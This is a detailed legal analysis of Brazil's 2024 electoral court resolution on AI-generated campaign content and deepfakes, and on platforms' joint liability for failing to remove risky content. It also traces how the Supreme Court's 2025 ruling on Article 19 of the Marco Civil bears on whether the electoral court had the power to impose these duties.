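# Platform liability in Brazil's 2024 electoral rules on AI under Justice Cármen Lúcia

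## The electoral court, Cármen Lúcia's role and the liability rule before 2024

Resolution 23.732 sets rules for election campaigning in Brazil. Justice Cármen Lúcia drafted it, and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted it on 27 February 2024, ahead of that October's municipal elections. It amended the court's standing rules on electoral propaganda to deal with artificial intelligence and online falsehoods. Campaigns must label content made with AI and may not use deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice) to harm or favour a candidacy. Internet platforms must act against electoral falsehoods without waiting for a judge's order. If they fail to take down certain risky content immediately during the election period, they become jointly liable, which means they are responsible for the whole harm alongside the person who posted it.

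For the ten years before the 2024 rules, a platform in Brazil was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Congress had debated a general law on platform duties, the Fake News Bill (PL 2630), but had not passed it. So the change came from the electoral court, whose power to make rules is limited by statute.

### A court that writes election rules

A specialised branch of Brazil's judiciary, headed by the TSE, both runs elections and judges election disputes. Many countries separate these two jobs. The TSE also issues binding rules, called resolutions, on how campaigns and voting work.

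The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has seven members. In February 2024 three of them, Alexandre de Moraes, Cármen Lúcia and Kassio Nunes Marques, also sat on the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's constitutional court. Raul Araújo and Isabel Gallotti came from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law, and Floriano de Azevedo Marques and André Ramos Tavares came from the bar. The presidency rotates among the STF justices, as Itabira Online (2024) explained when Cármen Lúcia's turn came. A justice who helps write an electoral rule at the TSE may therefore later hear a constitutional challenge to it at the STF.

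The rule-making power exists because the Elections Law (Law 9.504 of 1997) leaves a great deal of detail open. Article 105 of that law lets the TSE issue the instructions needed to carry it out, on four conditions:

- The court must issue them by 5 March of the election year. Only resolutions published by that date apply to the next election.
- They must be regulatory in character, which is to say that they implement the statute and do not replace it.
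- They may not restrict rights or create sanctions different from those in the law.
- The court must first hear the political parties' representatives at a public hearing.

The TSE met the 2024 deadline by one day, publishing the resolution in its official gazette, the *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico* (2024), on 4 March. The ban on new sanctions is harder to satisfy, because a platform's liability for failing to act unprompted must have a basis in the statute. Critics and defenders of the resolution have argued since its publication over where that basis is.

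Besides Article 105, the resolution's preamble cites the Electoral Code and Article 57-J of the Elections Law, under which the TSE regulates online campaigning in line with the technology of each election. In her vote, Cármen Lúcia also cited a 2016 internal rule that makes the court's election instructions permanent and permits changes only on listed grounds, including better practice and technological development. This is why the 2024 resolution takes the form of insertions (Articles 9-B, 9-C, 9-D and so on) into Resolution 23.610 of 2019. The TSE amended the same rules again for the 2026 general elections (Artigo 19, 2026).

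### The court-order rule

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014, set the general rule on platform liability. It covered "application providers", the term in Brazilian law for companies that offer a service over the internet, such as a social network or a search engine. A provider was liable for damage from users' content only if it received a specific court order and failed to make the content unavailable by the deadline set, within the technical limits of its service. There were exceptions, such as for intimate images published without consent. The article's stated purpose was to protect freedom of expression and prevent censorship. A company that risks damages over every complaint has a reason to delete any content that draws one, even if it is lawful. The court-order rule removed that reason by leaving it to a judge to decide what was illegal.

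The Elections Law had a similar rule for boosting, which means paying a platform to show content to more people. Under Article 57-B §4, a platform that sells boosting must keep a channel of communication with its users, and it is liable for damage from boosted content only if it fails to comply with a specific order by the electoral court's deadline. Congress required an order first even though the case for holding a platform responsible is strongest when it takes money to spread the message.

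Suppose that during a mayoral race someone posts a false claim that a candidate stole money meant for school meals. On Monday the candidate reports the post. The platform may delete it under its own terms of use, but if it leaves the post up it owes the candidate nothing, and only the author answers for the damage. On Wednesday an electoral judge finds the post unlawful and orders the platform to remove it within 24 hours, giving its exact web address. If the post is still there on Friday, the platform is liable too. Had a rival campaign paid to boost the post, Article 57-B §4 would have led to the same result. (In 2025 the STF narrowed Article 19 but kept it for offences against honour, so outside the electoral rules a defamed person is still in much this position.)

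The TSE's own standing rules followed the statutes. Article 28 §4 repeated the rule on boosted content. Article 32, citing the Marco Civil, penalized a platform only if it ignored a specific judicial decision on irregular propaganda. Electoral judges have a "police power" to stop irregular propaganda without waiting for anyone to sue, but Article 7, citing Article 19 of the Marco Civil, withheld that power when the problem was the content of an online message. In such cases the judge had to refer the matter to the electoral prosecutor.

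The court had already loosened this arrangement once, on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff. It authorised its president to extend a removal decision to identical copies of the same falsehood elsewhere online without a new request, as Brasil de Fato reported. The prosecutor-general challenged the measure the next day. At the STF, Fachin (2022) took the preliminary view that the TSE had not exceeded its rule-making power. The measure allowed orders to reach copies faster, but removal still required an order, and a platform that obeyed it was not liable. *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) places the real break in 2024, when the rules moved from removing unlawful content after the fact to preventing its spread.

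### From draft to vote

In 2023 Moraes, then president of the TSE, assigned Cármen Lúcia to prepare all the resolutions for the 2024 municipal elections and present them to the court. He also set up a working group from her office and the court's technical departments. The TSE published the drafts on its website, and any person or company could comment through an online form until 19 January 2024, according to O Jacaré's *Sugestões sobre regras para eleições municipais podem ser feitas até hoje* (2024). Three days of hearings followed. The TSE's official notice, *Audiência pública*, lists electoral propaganda for the last day, 25 January.

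In her vote, Cármen Lúcia counted 58 suggestions as adopted, 96 as adopted in part and 243, about three in five, as not adopted. She counted a suggestion as adopted if its idea was included, even if its proposed wording was not. The 96 adopted in part included proposals from the TSE's own justices and from experts in digital technology. Some of the 243 were not adopted only because the draft already covered them.

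The TSE published its decision on each suggestion in a table, the *Análise de Contribuições*, which sets the contributions beside the draft text. The key provision for platforms, a short paragraph in the draft's Article 9-B, required them to investigate boosted content and make it unavailable after "notification" that it was unlawful. The draft did not specify who had to notify the platform. If a complaint from any user was enough, the paragraph conflicted with Article 57-B §4.

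Contributors saw the problem, and nine proposals would have replaced the bare "notification" with a court order, a judicial decision or notice from a judge. Three more were meant to do the same by cross-reference, one to Article 57-B §4 and two to its copy in Article 28 §4 of the standing rules. Another would have required formal notice from a "competent authority". Cármen Lúcia rejected all of them. She accepted a proposal deleting the word "boosted", which extended the duty from paid content to unpaid posts, and another requiring platforms to remove the content before investigating.

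She also rejected a two-hour deadline and a fine of up to R$5,000 for late removal, so she did not favor severity across the board. The table lists the decision on each proposal without explaining it, and her vote gives only general grounds for the 243 rejections: conflict with the Constitution, statute or case law, no technical improvement, or a poor fit with the aims of the rules. It is unclear which of these applied to the court-order proposals. The court had a dozen versions of the old rule before it and declined to write it into the new duty.

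The origin of joint liability is less clear. The draft text printed in the table does not make platforms jointly liable or include anything like the list of risk cases in what became Article 9-E, and no contributor mentions either. One contributor proposed a new Article 9-E on the timing of algorithmic impact assessments, which suggests that the draft did not already have an article with that number.

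The proposal in the table closest to Article 9-E would have made platforms responsible for boosted content that carried electoral falsehoods or political violence, despite the protection of Article 32. The court rejected it along with other proposals that it classed as outside the scope of the draft and without enough support to justify inclusion. Yet the final Article 9-E goes further than that proposal because it also covers unpaid content.

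The joint liability rule was most likely added to the text between the hearing on 25 January and the vote on 27 February. This is an inference, and the table seems to omit part of the draft. Several contributors asked to delete or soften an Article 9-C on platforms' general duty to curb unlawful content, but the column for draft text does not include that article. Still, people who objected to that milder duty would very probably have objected to joint liability if they had seen it. The rule may have come from one of the justices or from the outside experts whose ideas informed the revision. Cármen Lúcia listed it in her vote among the main changes, but did not say where it came from or how it fitted with Article 19 or Article 57-B §4.

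If the inference is right, the parties and companies had no chance at the hearing to address the resolution's heaviest burden on platforms. That does not by itself breach Article 105, which requires a hearing before the court issues its rules but does not specify whether later additions need another. A hearing would be pointless if the court changed nothing afterwards. But the consultation lends less support to this rule than to the duties that contributors saw and contested.

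All seven justices backed the platform liability rule in the vote on 27 February 2024. The only dissent was partial and came from Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who objected to Article 28 §7-B, II, which bars a campaign from paying for search results keyed to a rival's name or nickname, even when the advertisement only praises the campaign that bought it. Several contributors had also asked the court to drop that ban.

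The resolution repealed several older provisions, but not Article 28 §4 or Article 32. The rules in force from 4 March 2024 therefore contained both the old requirement of a judicial decision and a new liability rule that did not mention one.

### Cármen Lúcia's offices

Cármen Lúcia was the TSE's vice-president while she worked on the resolution. She had led the court once before, in 2012 and 2013, as the first woman in the post, according to Congresso em Foco's *Cármen Lúcia assume presidência do TSE no lugar de Alexandre de Moraes*. Her colleagues elected her president again on 7 May 2024, a formality because the post rotates, and she took office on 3 June for a two-year term, with Nunes Marques as vice-president, Brasil de Fato reported. She presided over the October 2024 municipal elections, the first under the rules she had drafted, and was still president when the court revised those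 rules in March 2026.

Cármen Lúcia's term as the court's president could have run until 3 June 2026, but she brought the handover forward. In April she told the court that staying until June would leave her successor little more than 100 days before the general election of 4 October (Correio Braziliense, 2026). *Nunes Marques convida Bolsonaro e Collor para posse* (Azedo, 2026) gave 12 May as the date of Nunes Marques's swearing-in, and by 18 May he was signing the court's administrative acts as president.

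## What the 2024 resolution required and when liability began

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) required platforms to limit the spread of electoral falsehoods (Article 9-D), remove unlabeled AI campaign material (Article 9-B §4), and take down five kinds of risky content immediately or share liability for it (Article 9-E). They also had to obey removal orders, which could now cover edited copies and set deadlines under 24 hours (Articles 9-F and 9-G). One post can trigger several of these duties at once. Article 9-E is the hardest to apply because the TSE did not specify when the time for an "immediate" takedown begins.

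All four duties fall on application providers. The standing rules, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019), define the term broadly enough to include individuals, amateurs and non-profit services as well as companies. An AI company that runs a chatbot or an image generator online fits the definition. But the court set no separate duty for companies that develop AI models. It defined artificial intelligence in Article 37 but put the duty to label on whoever is responsible for the campaign material, not on the tool's maker.

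A developer that only trains a model for others to use had no obligations under the 2024 text. A company with its own chatbot may not have been covered either, because Article 9-D applies to providers that carry political and electoral content, and a private answer to one user may not count. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* that the 2024 rules did not deal with voters who ask generative AI about candidates. The TSE added rules on that in 2026.

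### The duty of care

Under Article 9-D, a provider must adopt and publicise measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts" that could harm the integrity of the electoral process. The article lists six. The provider must:

- write and apply terms of use and content policies that serve this aim;
- set up effective reporting channels for users and for public and private institutions;
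- plan and carry out preventive and corrective action, which includes improving its recommendation systems;
- disclose the results of that action;
- assess, in each election year, the impact of its services on the integrity of the election, including the risk of gender-based political violence;
- improve its technical and operational capacity.

Most of this is organisational work, but two paragraphs deal with individual posts. Paragraph 1 bars platforms from selling boosting, including paid priority in search results, for such falsehoods. Under paragraph 2, a platform that detects such a falsehood or receives a user's report of one must take "immediate and effective" steps to end boosting, monetisation and access. It must also investigate the accounts involved so that the content does not return. Under paragraph 4, these duties apply even without notice from a judge. If a platform has already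 boosted a falsehood, paragraph 3 lets the electoral courts order it to boost a correction, free of charge and with the same reach.

The word "integrity" narrows the duty. Article 9-C, which binds campaigns, covers content that could damage either the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. Articles 9-D and 9-E mention only integrity. A false voting date plainly falls within them. A lie about a candidate's past seems to concern the balance of the contest. If so, the platform in the earlier example would not be liable for the invented theft of school-meal money without a court order. The text does not settle this, because Article 9-E describes integrity as "including" voting, counting and totalling, so the term could cover other matters.

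Lucia Maria Teixeira Ferreira, a lawyer and retired state prosecutor, reads Article 9-D as a small regulatory system inspired by the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The European law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and undergo independent audits. Article 9-D requires no audits and applies the same duties to platforms of every size. Ferreira notes that it also sets no minimum content for the impact assessment, no deadline within the election year for completing it, and no recipient for the information platforms must disclose.

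Ferreira argues that platforms must show that their measures had measurable effects, and calls this an obligation of result. That goes further than the wording of Article 9-D, which requires platforms to adopt measures and allows for a mere reduction in circulation. The article also sets no penalty for a breach, such as never writing an impact assessment, and Ferreira finds strong signs that the electoral courts lack the tools to enforce it.

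### AI material without a label

The resolution defines synthetic content as image, video, audio, text or a virtual object generated or significantly modified by digital technology, including AI. Under Article 9-B, a campaign that uses AI to create or alter images or sounds must disclose, explicitly and prominently, that the material is fabricated or manipulated and which technology it used. Audio must carry the notice at the start. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, and a video must meet the requirements for both audio and still images. Printed material must carry the notice on every page. The rule exempts adjustments to picture or sound quality, logos, and the customary montage that places a candidate beside a supporter in a single photograph.

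If the campaign leaves out the label, Article 9-B §4 calls for the material's immediate removal, on the platform's own initiative or by court order. The same paragraph covers campaign chatbots and avatars, which also need the disclosure and may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A platform that hosts a chatbot posing as the candidate must therefore shut it off.

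Article 9-C §1 separately bans deepfakes that use the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The ban applies even if the person consented or the content is labelled. A candidate whose campaign breaks it can lose their registration or, after the election, their seat. The definition covers only audio and video, so a fabricated photograph of a rival is synthetic content but not a deepfake. The photograph is still unlawful under the opening of Article 9-C if it spreads a falsehood that could harm the election. Article 9-B §4 refers only to the labelling and chatbot rules, so the TSE told platforms to remove unlabelled synthetic videos on their own initiative but did not tell them to do the same for deepfakes.

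### The five risk cases

Article 9-E makes application providers jointly liable, "civilly and administratively", if they fail to make content and accounts unavailable immediately during the election period in five cases:

- **Item I:** anti-democratic conduct, information and acts that match listed offences in the Penal Code.
- **Item II:** notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including voting, counting and totalling.
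- **Item III:** grave, direct and immediate threats of violence, or incitement to it, against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff, or against the judiciary's buildings in order to obstruct the constitutional powers or overthrow the democratic state.
- **Item IV:** hateful conduct or speech, including the promotion of racism, homophobia, and Nazi or fascist ideologies.
- **Item V:** content that someone has fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, in breach of the resolution's labelling rules.

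The drafting is uneven. Item IV requires no link to elections, so its wording covers a racist post about a footballer in September of an election year. Item I cites the "sole paragraph" of Article 296 of the Penal Code, but that article deals with forged public seals and has no sole paragraph. The court probably meant Article 286, whose sole paragraph punishes inciting the armed forces against the constitutional powers. Item II is slightly narrower than the duty of care in Article 9-D, because it covers only facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, while Article 9-D also covers facts that could affect it.

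The resolution does not define "election period", although Article 37 defines 35 other terms. The period most naturally starts on 16 August of the election year, when online campaigning may begin. Its end is less clear, but it can hardly be the close of voting, because item II covers counting and totalling, which happen afterwards. The period might run until the courts certify the winners. The attack on the STF, Congress and the presidential palace on 8 January 2023 came ten weeks after the presidential runoff. Posts calling for something similar could therefore fall outside Article 9-E, even though items I and III seem written with such events in mind.

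The other duties last longer. Article 3-C extends the AI rules of Articles 9-B and 9-C beyond the campaign, so unlabelled political material may have to be removed at any time of year. Article 3-C does not mention the duty of care in Article 9-D, but Ferreira considers it hasty to conclude that this duty lapses between campaigns, because reporting channels and impact assessments need preparation long before a campaign opens. The wording of the neighbouring articles supports her reading, since the court wrote "during the election period" into Article 9-E and left it out of Article 9-D.

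A "civilly" liable platform owes damages, which a defamed or threatened individual could claim. It is less clear who could sue over a lie about vote counting, because it harms the electorate as a whole.

The word "administratively" is even vaguer. *O Poder de Polícia a Partir das Resoluções do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2022), a guide from Rio Grande do Sul's regional electoral court (TRE-RS), explains that a judge who uses police power over campaign material acts only as an administrative authority. If so, administrative liability would mean measures the electoral courts take as supervisors of the campaign, apart from any award of damages. But Article 9-E names no fine, procedure or responsible authority. The nearest measure in the standing rules is Article 36, which lets the courts suspend access to unlawful content for up to 24 hours at the request of a prosecutor, candidate or party,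 and double the period with each repetition. A platform could therefore tell that it faced administrative liability, but not what penalty to expect. Article 9-E also doesn't mention criminal liability, which *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral*, by Baqueiro, Santana and Falcão, examines as a possibility for platforms that leave up attacks on the democratic state.

### Removal orders and edited copies

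Judges could still order removals under the ordinary procedure in Article 38 of the standing rules. An order must give reasons and the exact web address of the content, and must allow at least 24 hours to comply unless exceptional circumstances justify less. Articles 9-F and 9-G speed up the removal of falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts.

Article 9-F requires local judges to follow the full TSE's decisions on substantially similar content. For example, the TSE might order the removal of a video claiming that voting machines add votes to one party, and a week later a mayoral campaign in another state might post it with a new caption and soundtrack. If the two versions are substantially similar, the local judge must order the new one removed and may give the platform less than 24 hours to do it. If the TSE has decided to leave a video up, local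 judges may not order its removal, and anyone affected can challenge a judge who goes beyond the precedent.

Article 9-F binds judges and does not by itself require a platform to search for copies. The platform still receives an order that gives the address of each copy. The platform's duty to keep the content from reappearing comes from Article 9-D §2.

Article 9-G sets up a public repository of the TSE's decisions. The platform must log its compliance there and, if the court orders it, upload the removed file, screenshots of the comments, the poster's IP address and the engagement figures. The court keeps everything but the engagement figures sealed.

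### When the clock starts

The TSE's October 2022 measure had set a precise deadline, with a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour starting two hours after the platform received the removal decision. Article 9-E uses only the word "immediate". In her vote, published with the TSE's signed *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), Cármen Lúcia traced the duty of care to the social function that the Constitution assigns to everyone, but she repeated "immediate" without explaining it. Liability could therefore start at any of four points.

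On one reading, a platform would be liable for risky content from the moment it was published. Article 9-D §2 requires platforms to act once they detect content or a user reports it, and Article 9-E does not repeat that condition. A court could conclude that the omission was deliberate. But a platform could then avoid liability only by screening every post before publication, and the word "immediate" in Article 9-E is weak support for such a demanding requirement. This reading would also be hard to reconcile with a duty of care that platforms can meet by reducing falsehoods as well as by preventing them.

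Dating liability from when the platform knew of the content matches "detect" in Article 9-D §2. It is also fairer, since a platform cannot remove content it has not found. But it is hard to decide what counts as knowledge, because software may flag a clip as suspicious hours before an employee watches it. A platform might also avoid looking for such content, although doing so deliberately would breach its preventive duties under Article 9-D.

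Article 9-D §2 supports dating liability from a user's notice equally well, and a report leaves a record with a time on it. But the article sets no requirements for the report, so a rival campaign could send thousands, most of them wrong. A notice also doesn't settle whether the post is unlawful, so the platform has to judge that itself and is liable if it wrongly leaves the post up.

On one reading, liability under Article 9-E begins with a court order, which would bring the article into line with the court-order rule. Supporters of this reading can point out that Article 9-D §4 dispenses with judicial notice only for measures in "this article", meaning Article 9-D. They can also cite Article 9-G §5, which requires judges to follow the repository of decisions to ensure compliance with Article 9-E. That cross-reference looks like a mistake, though, because Article 9-F is the one that requires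 judges to consult the repository. Such a mistake would be expected if someone inserted Article 9-E late and the later articles moved down a letter.

The stronger objection to this reading is that Article 9-E would add very little, because a platform was already liable for ignoring an order. "Immediate" would also be an odd word for a deadline that is normally at least 24 hours. The TSE had also already declined to write a court-order requirement into the duty that became Article 9-D.

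The best-supported reading is that the platform's time to act started when it learned of the content or a user notified it, whichever came first. The support is firmest for item II, because Article 9-D §2 covers the same kind of falsehood. For threats and hate speech, the reading rests only on an analogy with that article. For unlabelled AI material, the nearest provision is Article 9-B §4, which calls for the platform to act on its own initiative and does not mention notice. Even where the starting point is clear, the text does not specify whether "immediate" allows ten minutes or ten hours.

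Boosted content complicates this further, because Article 28 §4 still required a court order before a platform could be liable for it. Read literally, the rules would make a platform that ignores a user's report liable for a free post but not for the same post if it were boosted. One would expect the opposite, especially as Article 9-D §1 forbids selling the boost.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read Article 28 §4, which refers only to damage, as protecting the platform from civil claims over boosted content but not from administrative liability under Article 9-E. Another is to treat the five risk cases as exceptions to Article 28 §4. But that paragraph copies a statute, and the court may not have the power to make exceptions to a statute by resolution.

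### Four clips, ten days before a vote

Take 26 September 2024, ten days before the first round of the municipal elections, and four clips that nobody has paid to boost.

If a mayoral campaign posts an unlabelled AI video of a hospital it promises to build, it breaks Article 9-B, even if the video shows no real person. The platform must then remove the video under §4 of that article, and if it does not do so immediately, it is jointly liable under item V of Article 9-E. The duty of care against falsehoods does not apply, because a picture of a future hospital is not a lie about the electoral process. The platform's practical problem is recognising that the video was made with AI when it has no label.

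Another campaign posts a correctly labelled deepfake in which a dead former mayor endorses its candidate, with the consent of the mayor's family. Article 9-C §1 still bans the clip, and the candidate could lose their registration over it. But because the campaign followed the labelling rules, the platform has no duty to remove the clip under Article 9-B §4, and item V does not apply. Unless the clip also threatens the integrity of the electoral process, the platform can leave it up until a judge orders otherwise. The harmless hospital video therefore exposes the platform to more liability than the banned deepfake does. The TSE reworded item V in 2026.

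The third clip is an unlabelled AI video in which a supposed technician says that voting machines change votes. Article 9-D and item II of Article 9-E clearly cover it, whoever posted it, and would do so even if it were labelled. If it is campaign material, item V also applies. If the TSE has already ordered the removal of a substantially similar video used in campaign material, Article 9-F requires the local judge to order this one removed too.

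Whether the platform is liable for a clip can depend on when the clock starts. Suppose the clip goes up at 8 a.m., the platform's software flags it at 9, and a user reports it at noon. At 6 p.m. a judge orders the platform to remove it by midnight, and the platform does so at 8 p.m. The platform took twelve hours counting from publication, eleven from the software's flag, if that amounts to knowledge, and eight from the user's report. If the clock starts with the order, the platform met the deadline with four hours to spare and owes nothing.

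Finally, a voter might use AI to make two candidates sing a duet about potholes, and add no label. Under Article 28 §6 of the standing rules, a private person's spontaneous comment is not campaign propaganda, even if it praises or criticises a candidate. The labelling duty covers only propaganda, so the voter has not broken it, and neither Article 9-B §4 nor item V should apply. The joke is also not a false statement about the electoral process, so the platform has no duty to remove it.

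That protection ends if the clip offends a candidate's honour or image, or spreads facts the voter knows to be untrue. The deepfake ban appears in an article about propaganda, but the sentence containing the ban does not use that word and makes no exception for satire. A moderator with minutes to decide may also be unable to tell an ordinary voter from an undeclared campaign worker. If the moderator wrongly leaves the clip up, the platform may be jointly liable. Deleting it carried no comparable risk under the 2024 rules, which did not require the platform to give the voter reasons or a chance to appeal.

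## Whether the court could impose these duties: the Marco Civil, the Fake News Bill and the Supreme Court

The argument that the TSE exceeded its power runs as follows:

1. The TSE may issue rules to carry out the Elections Law, but those rules may not restrict rights or create sanctions that the law does not contain.
2. In February 2024 Article 19 of the Marco Civil and Article 57-B §4 of the Elections Law both made a platform's liability for users' content depend on a court order.
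3. Article 9-E makes platforms liable without an order.
4. The TSE therefore changed the law, which only Congress may do.

Four months before the municipal elections, Henrique Zétola and André Marsiglia argued in Instituto Sivis' *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* (2024) that the TSE had cut short a debate that belonged to Congress, though they accepted that deepfakes and online falsehoods needed rules. They wanted Article 9-E repealed after the elections and urged opponents to prepare a constitutional challenge. In *Desafios na regulação de Big Techs*, Poffo, Archegas and Furtado (2024) looked more closely at the clash with the Marco Civil and asked whether it made the resolution unconstitutional.

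### Replies from the statutes

The easiest reply is that Article 9-E still requires a court order. Boselli and colleagues list such an order among the events that could start the platform's time to act. A judge who wanted to uphold the article could read it as requiring one, since courts generally prefer an interpretation that keeps a regulation within its statute. But the TSE probably did not mean this, because it had refused to make the platforms' duty depend on a court order.

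Another reply is that the Marco Civil does not govern campaigns. In an October 2022 decision, Justice Edson Fachin wrote that ordinary internet communication and online political propaganda fall under different legal regimes. The Procuradoria-Geral da República (2022) quoted him in its appeal against the decision. If he is right, the TSE need not follow Article 19 when it regulates a campaign.

But the Elections Law also makes platform liability depend on a judge's decision. Congress added Article 57-B §4, the rule on boosted content, in 2017, three years after it passed the Marco Civil. Article 57-F penalizes a company hosting a campaign's material only if the company ignores notice of a decision that the material is irregular. Article 57-J requires the TSE to adapt the rules on online campaigning to current technology, but those rules include these two. Fachin's distinction therefore supports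 Article 9-E mainly for unpaid posts by people outside the campaigns, which the Elections Law leaves largely to the Marco Civil.

### Cármen Lúcia's reasons

In her vote, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2024) published with the resolution, Cármen Lúcia called the new obligations indispensable if platforms are to meet their duty of care and the social function that the Constitution establishes for everyone. Her examples were curbing electoral falsehoods, boosting corrections free of charge and keeping a public archive of political advertisements. She did not argue from the wording of either statute. Article 9-D §4 also bases the preventive duties on the duty of care and social function.

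She cited no article of the Constitution for this. The best-known provisions on social function require owners to use their property in a way that also serves society. Applied to platforms, the idea would mean that a company that carries much of a country's political debate already owes the public some care over how it does so. If so, the TSE only spelled out an existing duty, which would answer the objection that its rules went beyond the law.

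This works reasonably well for reporting channels and impact assessments but less well for damages, because a social function does not by itself determine how much care a platform owes or what it must pay if it falls short. Congress had settled the question of what platforms must pay in Article 19, and its reason, freedom of expression, was also constitutional. A court would ordinarily have to hold the article unconstitutional before setting that choice aside in favour of a general principle, and the STF had not done so as of February 2024.

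In her vote, she uses these two grounds only to support the item on platforms' obligations. She covers joint liability in a separate item, where she gives no reason for it.

### The 2022 precedent

Defenders of the resolution have better support in the STF's ruling on Resolution 23.714, the October 2022 measure that extended removal orders to identical copies. It also banned sharing falsehoods that affect the integrity of the electoral process, and allowed the TSE to suspend accounts that habitually spread them and to restrict whole platforms that repeatedly disobeyed its orders. Moraes, who presented the measure to the TSE, wrote in his report that disinformation complaints sent to platforms had risen 1,671 per cent since the 2020 elections (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, *Resolução nº 23.714, de 20 de outubro de 2022*, 2022).

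Then prosecutor-general Augusto Aras challenged that measure in ADI 7261, arguing that the TSE had created prohibitions, procedures and higher fines that had no basis in statute. Critics later made much the same argument about Article 9-E. On 19 December 2023, ten weeks before the TSE voted on the 2024 rules, the STF upheld the resolution in full, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025). Moraes, who had written the resolution, voted with the majority.

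Fachin, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the Constitution makes the electoral courts responsible for regulating campaign propaganda and protecting the integrity of elections, and that the resolution fell within that mandate. He had gone further in 2022, when he refused to suspend the measure, writing that regulations can do more than repeat the statute and that the TSE should have room to experiment with rules against disinformation. His practical argument was that campaigns are short and a falsehood can do immeasurable damage between its discovery and its removal.

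This ruling makes it hard to argue that the TSE may only fill in the details of a statute, because the STF accepted fines and account suspensions that Aras said no law provided for. But ADI 7261 does not settle whether a platform can be liable without a judge's decision, because the 2022 resolution still relied on orders. Fachin also rejected the charge of censorship partly because the judicial control came after publication and lasted only for the electoral period. Article 9-E also applies only during the electoral period, but it leaves the initial judgement to the company.

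Justice André Mendonça dissented in part. He would have struck down the suspension of accounts and the restriction of platforms, because both prevent lawful future speech in order to stop further violations. The same objection applies to Article 9-E, which requires platforms to take down accounts as well as posts.

### The STF narrows the court-order rule

The statutory argument lost much of its force on 26 June 2025, when the STF held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. It decided two old cases together, known as Themes 987 and 533. In one, somebody had used a fake Facebook profile to insult people. In the other, users of Orkut, a defunct social network, had set up a community to mock a teacher. The majority found that the court-order rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. As STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por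 conteúdo de terceiros* (2025) explains, a platform's liability now depends on the kind of content:

- **Crimes and unlawful acts in general, and fake accounts:** the platform is liable if it leaves the content up after a notice, which need not come from a court.
- **Offences against honour:** liability still requires a court order.
- **Paid advertisements, boosted content and networks of bots:** the court presumes the platform liable even without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
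- **A closed list of grave crimes,** including attacks on democracy, terrorism, incitement to discrimination, violence against women and sexual crimes against children: the platform must act immediately and without notice, but is liable under this heading only for a "systemic failure", meaning that it lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. A single post falls under the notice rule.
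- **E-mail, closed video or voice meetings and private messages:** the court-order rule still applies.

Cármen Lúcia voted against Article 19 on 25 June, according to Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*. MercoPress (2025) lists her among the justices who favoured holding platforms directly liable, a position that matched the rule she had put before the TSE. Fachin, who had defended the TSE's powers in ADI 7261, and Nunes Marques, who had backed the 2024 resolution, voted to keep Article 19. A justice can consistently believe that the electoral court may set stricter rules for a campaign and that the general law should stay as Congress wrote it.

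The STF seems to have borrowed from the TSE. Its list of anti-democratic offences cites the same provisions as item I of Article 9-E, except for the TSE's miscited Article 296. Both texts also make platforms liable for failing to make content unavailable immediately. But the STF added protections that Article 9-E lacks. It required proof of fault, excluded isolated posts from the strictest duty and confirmed that the author of a removed post may ask a judge to restore it.

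The STF received thirteen motions to clarify the ruling and settled the final text on 17 June 2026, unanimously according to Itabira Online. Baker McKenzie's *STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* (2026) describes several changes that bring the general law closer to the electoral rules. A platform that ignores a valid notice is now jointly liable with the author, whereas the 2025 text implied only secondary liability. The presumption about paid content is now a presumption of fault, which the platform can rebut.

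The STF also gave a new defence to platforms that review a notice diligently: they are not liable for leaving up content if there was reasonable doubt that it was illegal. This defence, which Article 9-E lacks, would matter a good deal in a campaign, where companies must decide whether a true statement is "gravely decontextualised".

### The exception for elections

Whether a platform can use that defence in an electoral case depends on a clause in item 2 of the 2025 thesis, which makes the STF's new reading of Article 19 subject to the specific provisions of electoral legislation and to the TSE's own rules. Neither Baker McKenzie nor WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026), an entry in Stanford's database of platform liability law, reports any change to this clause in 2026. Baker McKenzie also reports that the STF preserved the core of its earlier text, so the clause most likely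 survives.

A platform sued under Article 9-E cannot simply reply that the STF now requires a systemic failure, or allows for reasonable doubt, because the TSE's rules take precedence within their field. A judge might still use those ideas to interpret the article. Boselli and colleagues argue that the TSE should not ignore the STF's standards, since the STF adopted them to protect democracy.

The exception determines which rules apply, not whether the TSE had the power to make them, so a rule that breached Article 105 in 2024 would still breach it. But the STF is unlikely to have made an exception for rules that it considered void. Anyone who challenges Article 9-E must now persuade a court that has upheld the TSE's stricter measures of 2022, abandoned most of Article 19 and expressly deferred to the TSE on elections.

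The older objection still holds for the 2024 elections. The STF applied its ruling only from 5 August 2025, with an exception for content that stayed online after that date. If a candidate sued over a post that a platform was slow to take down in October 2024, the platform could invoke Article 19 in its original form, and the court hearing the case would have to decide whether the TSE was entitled to depart from it.

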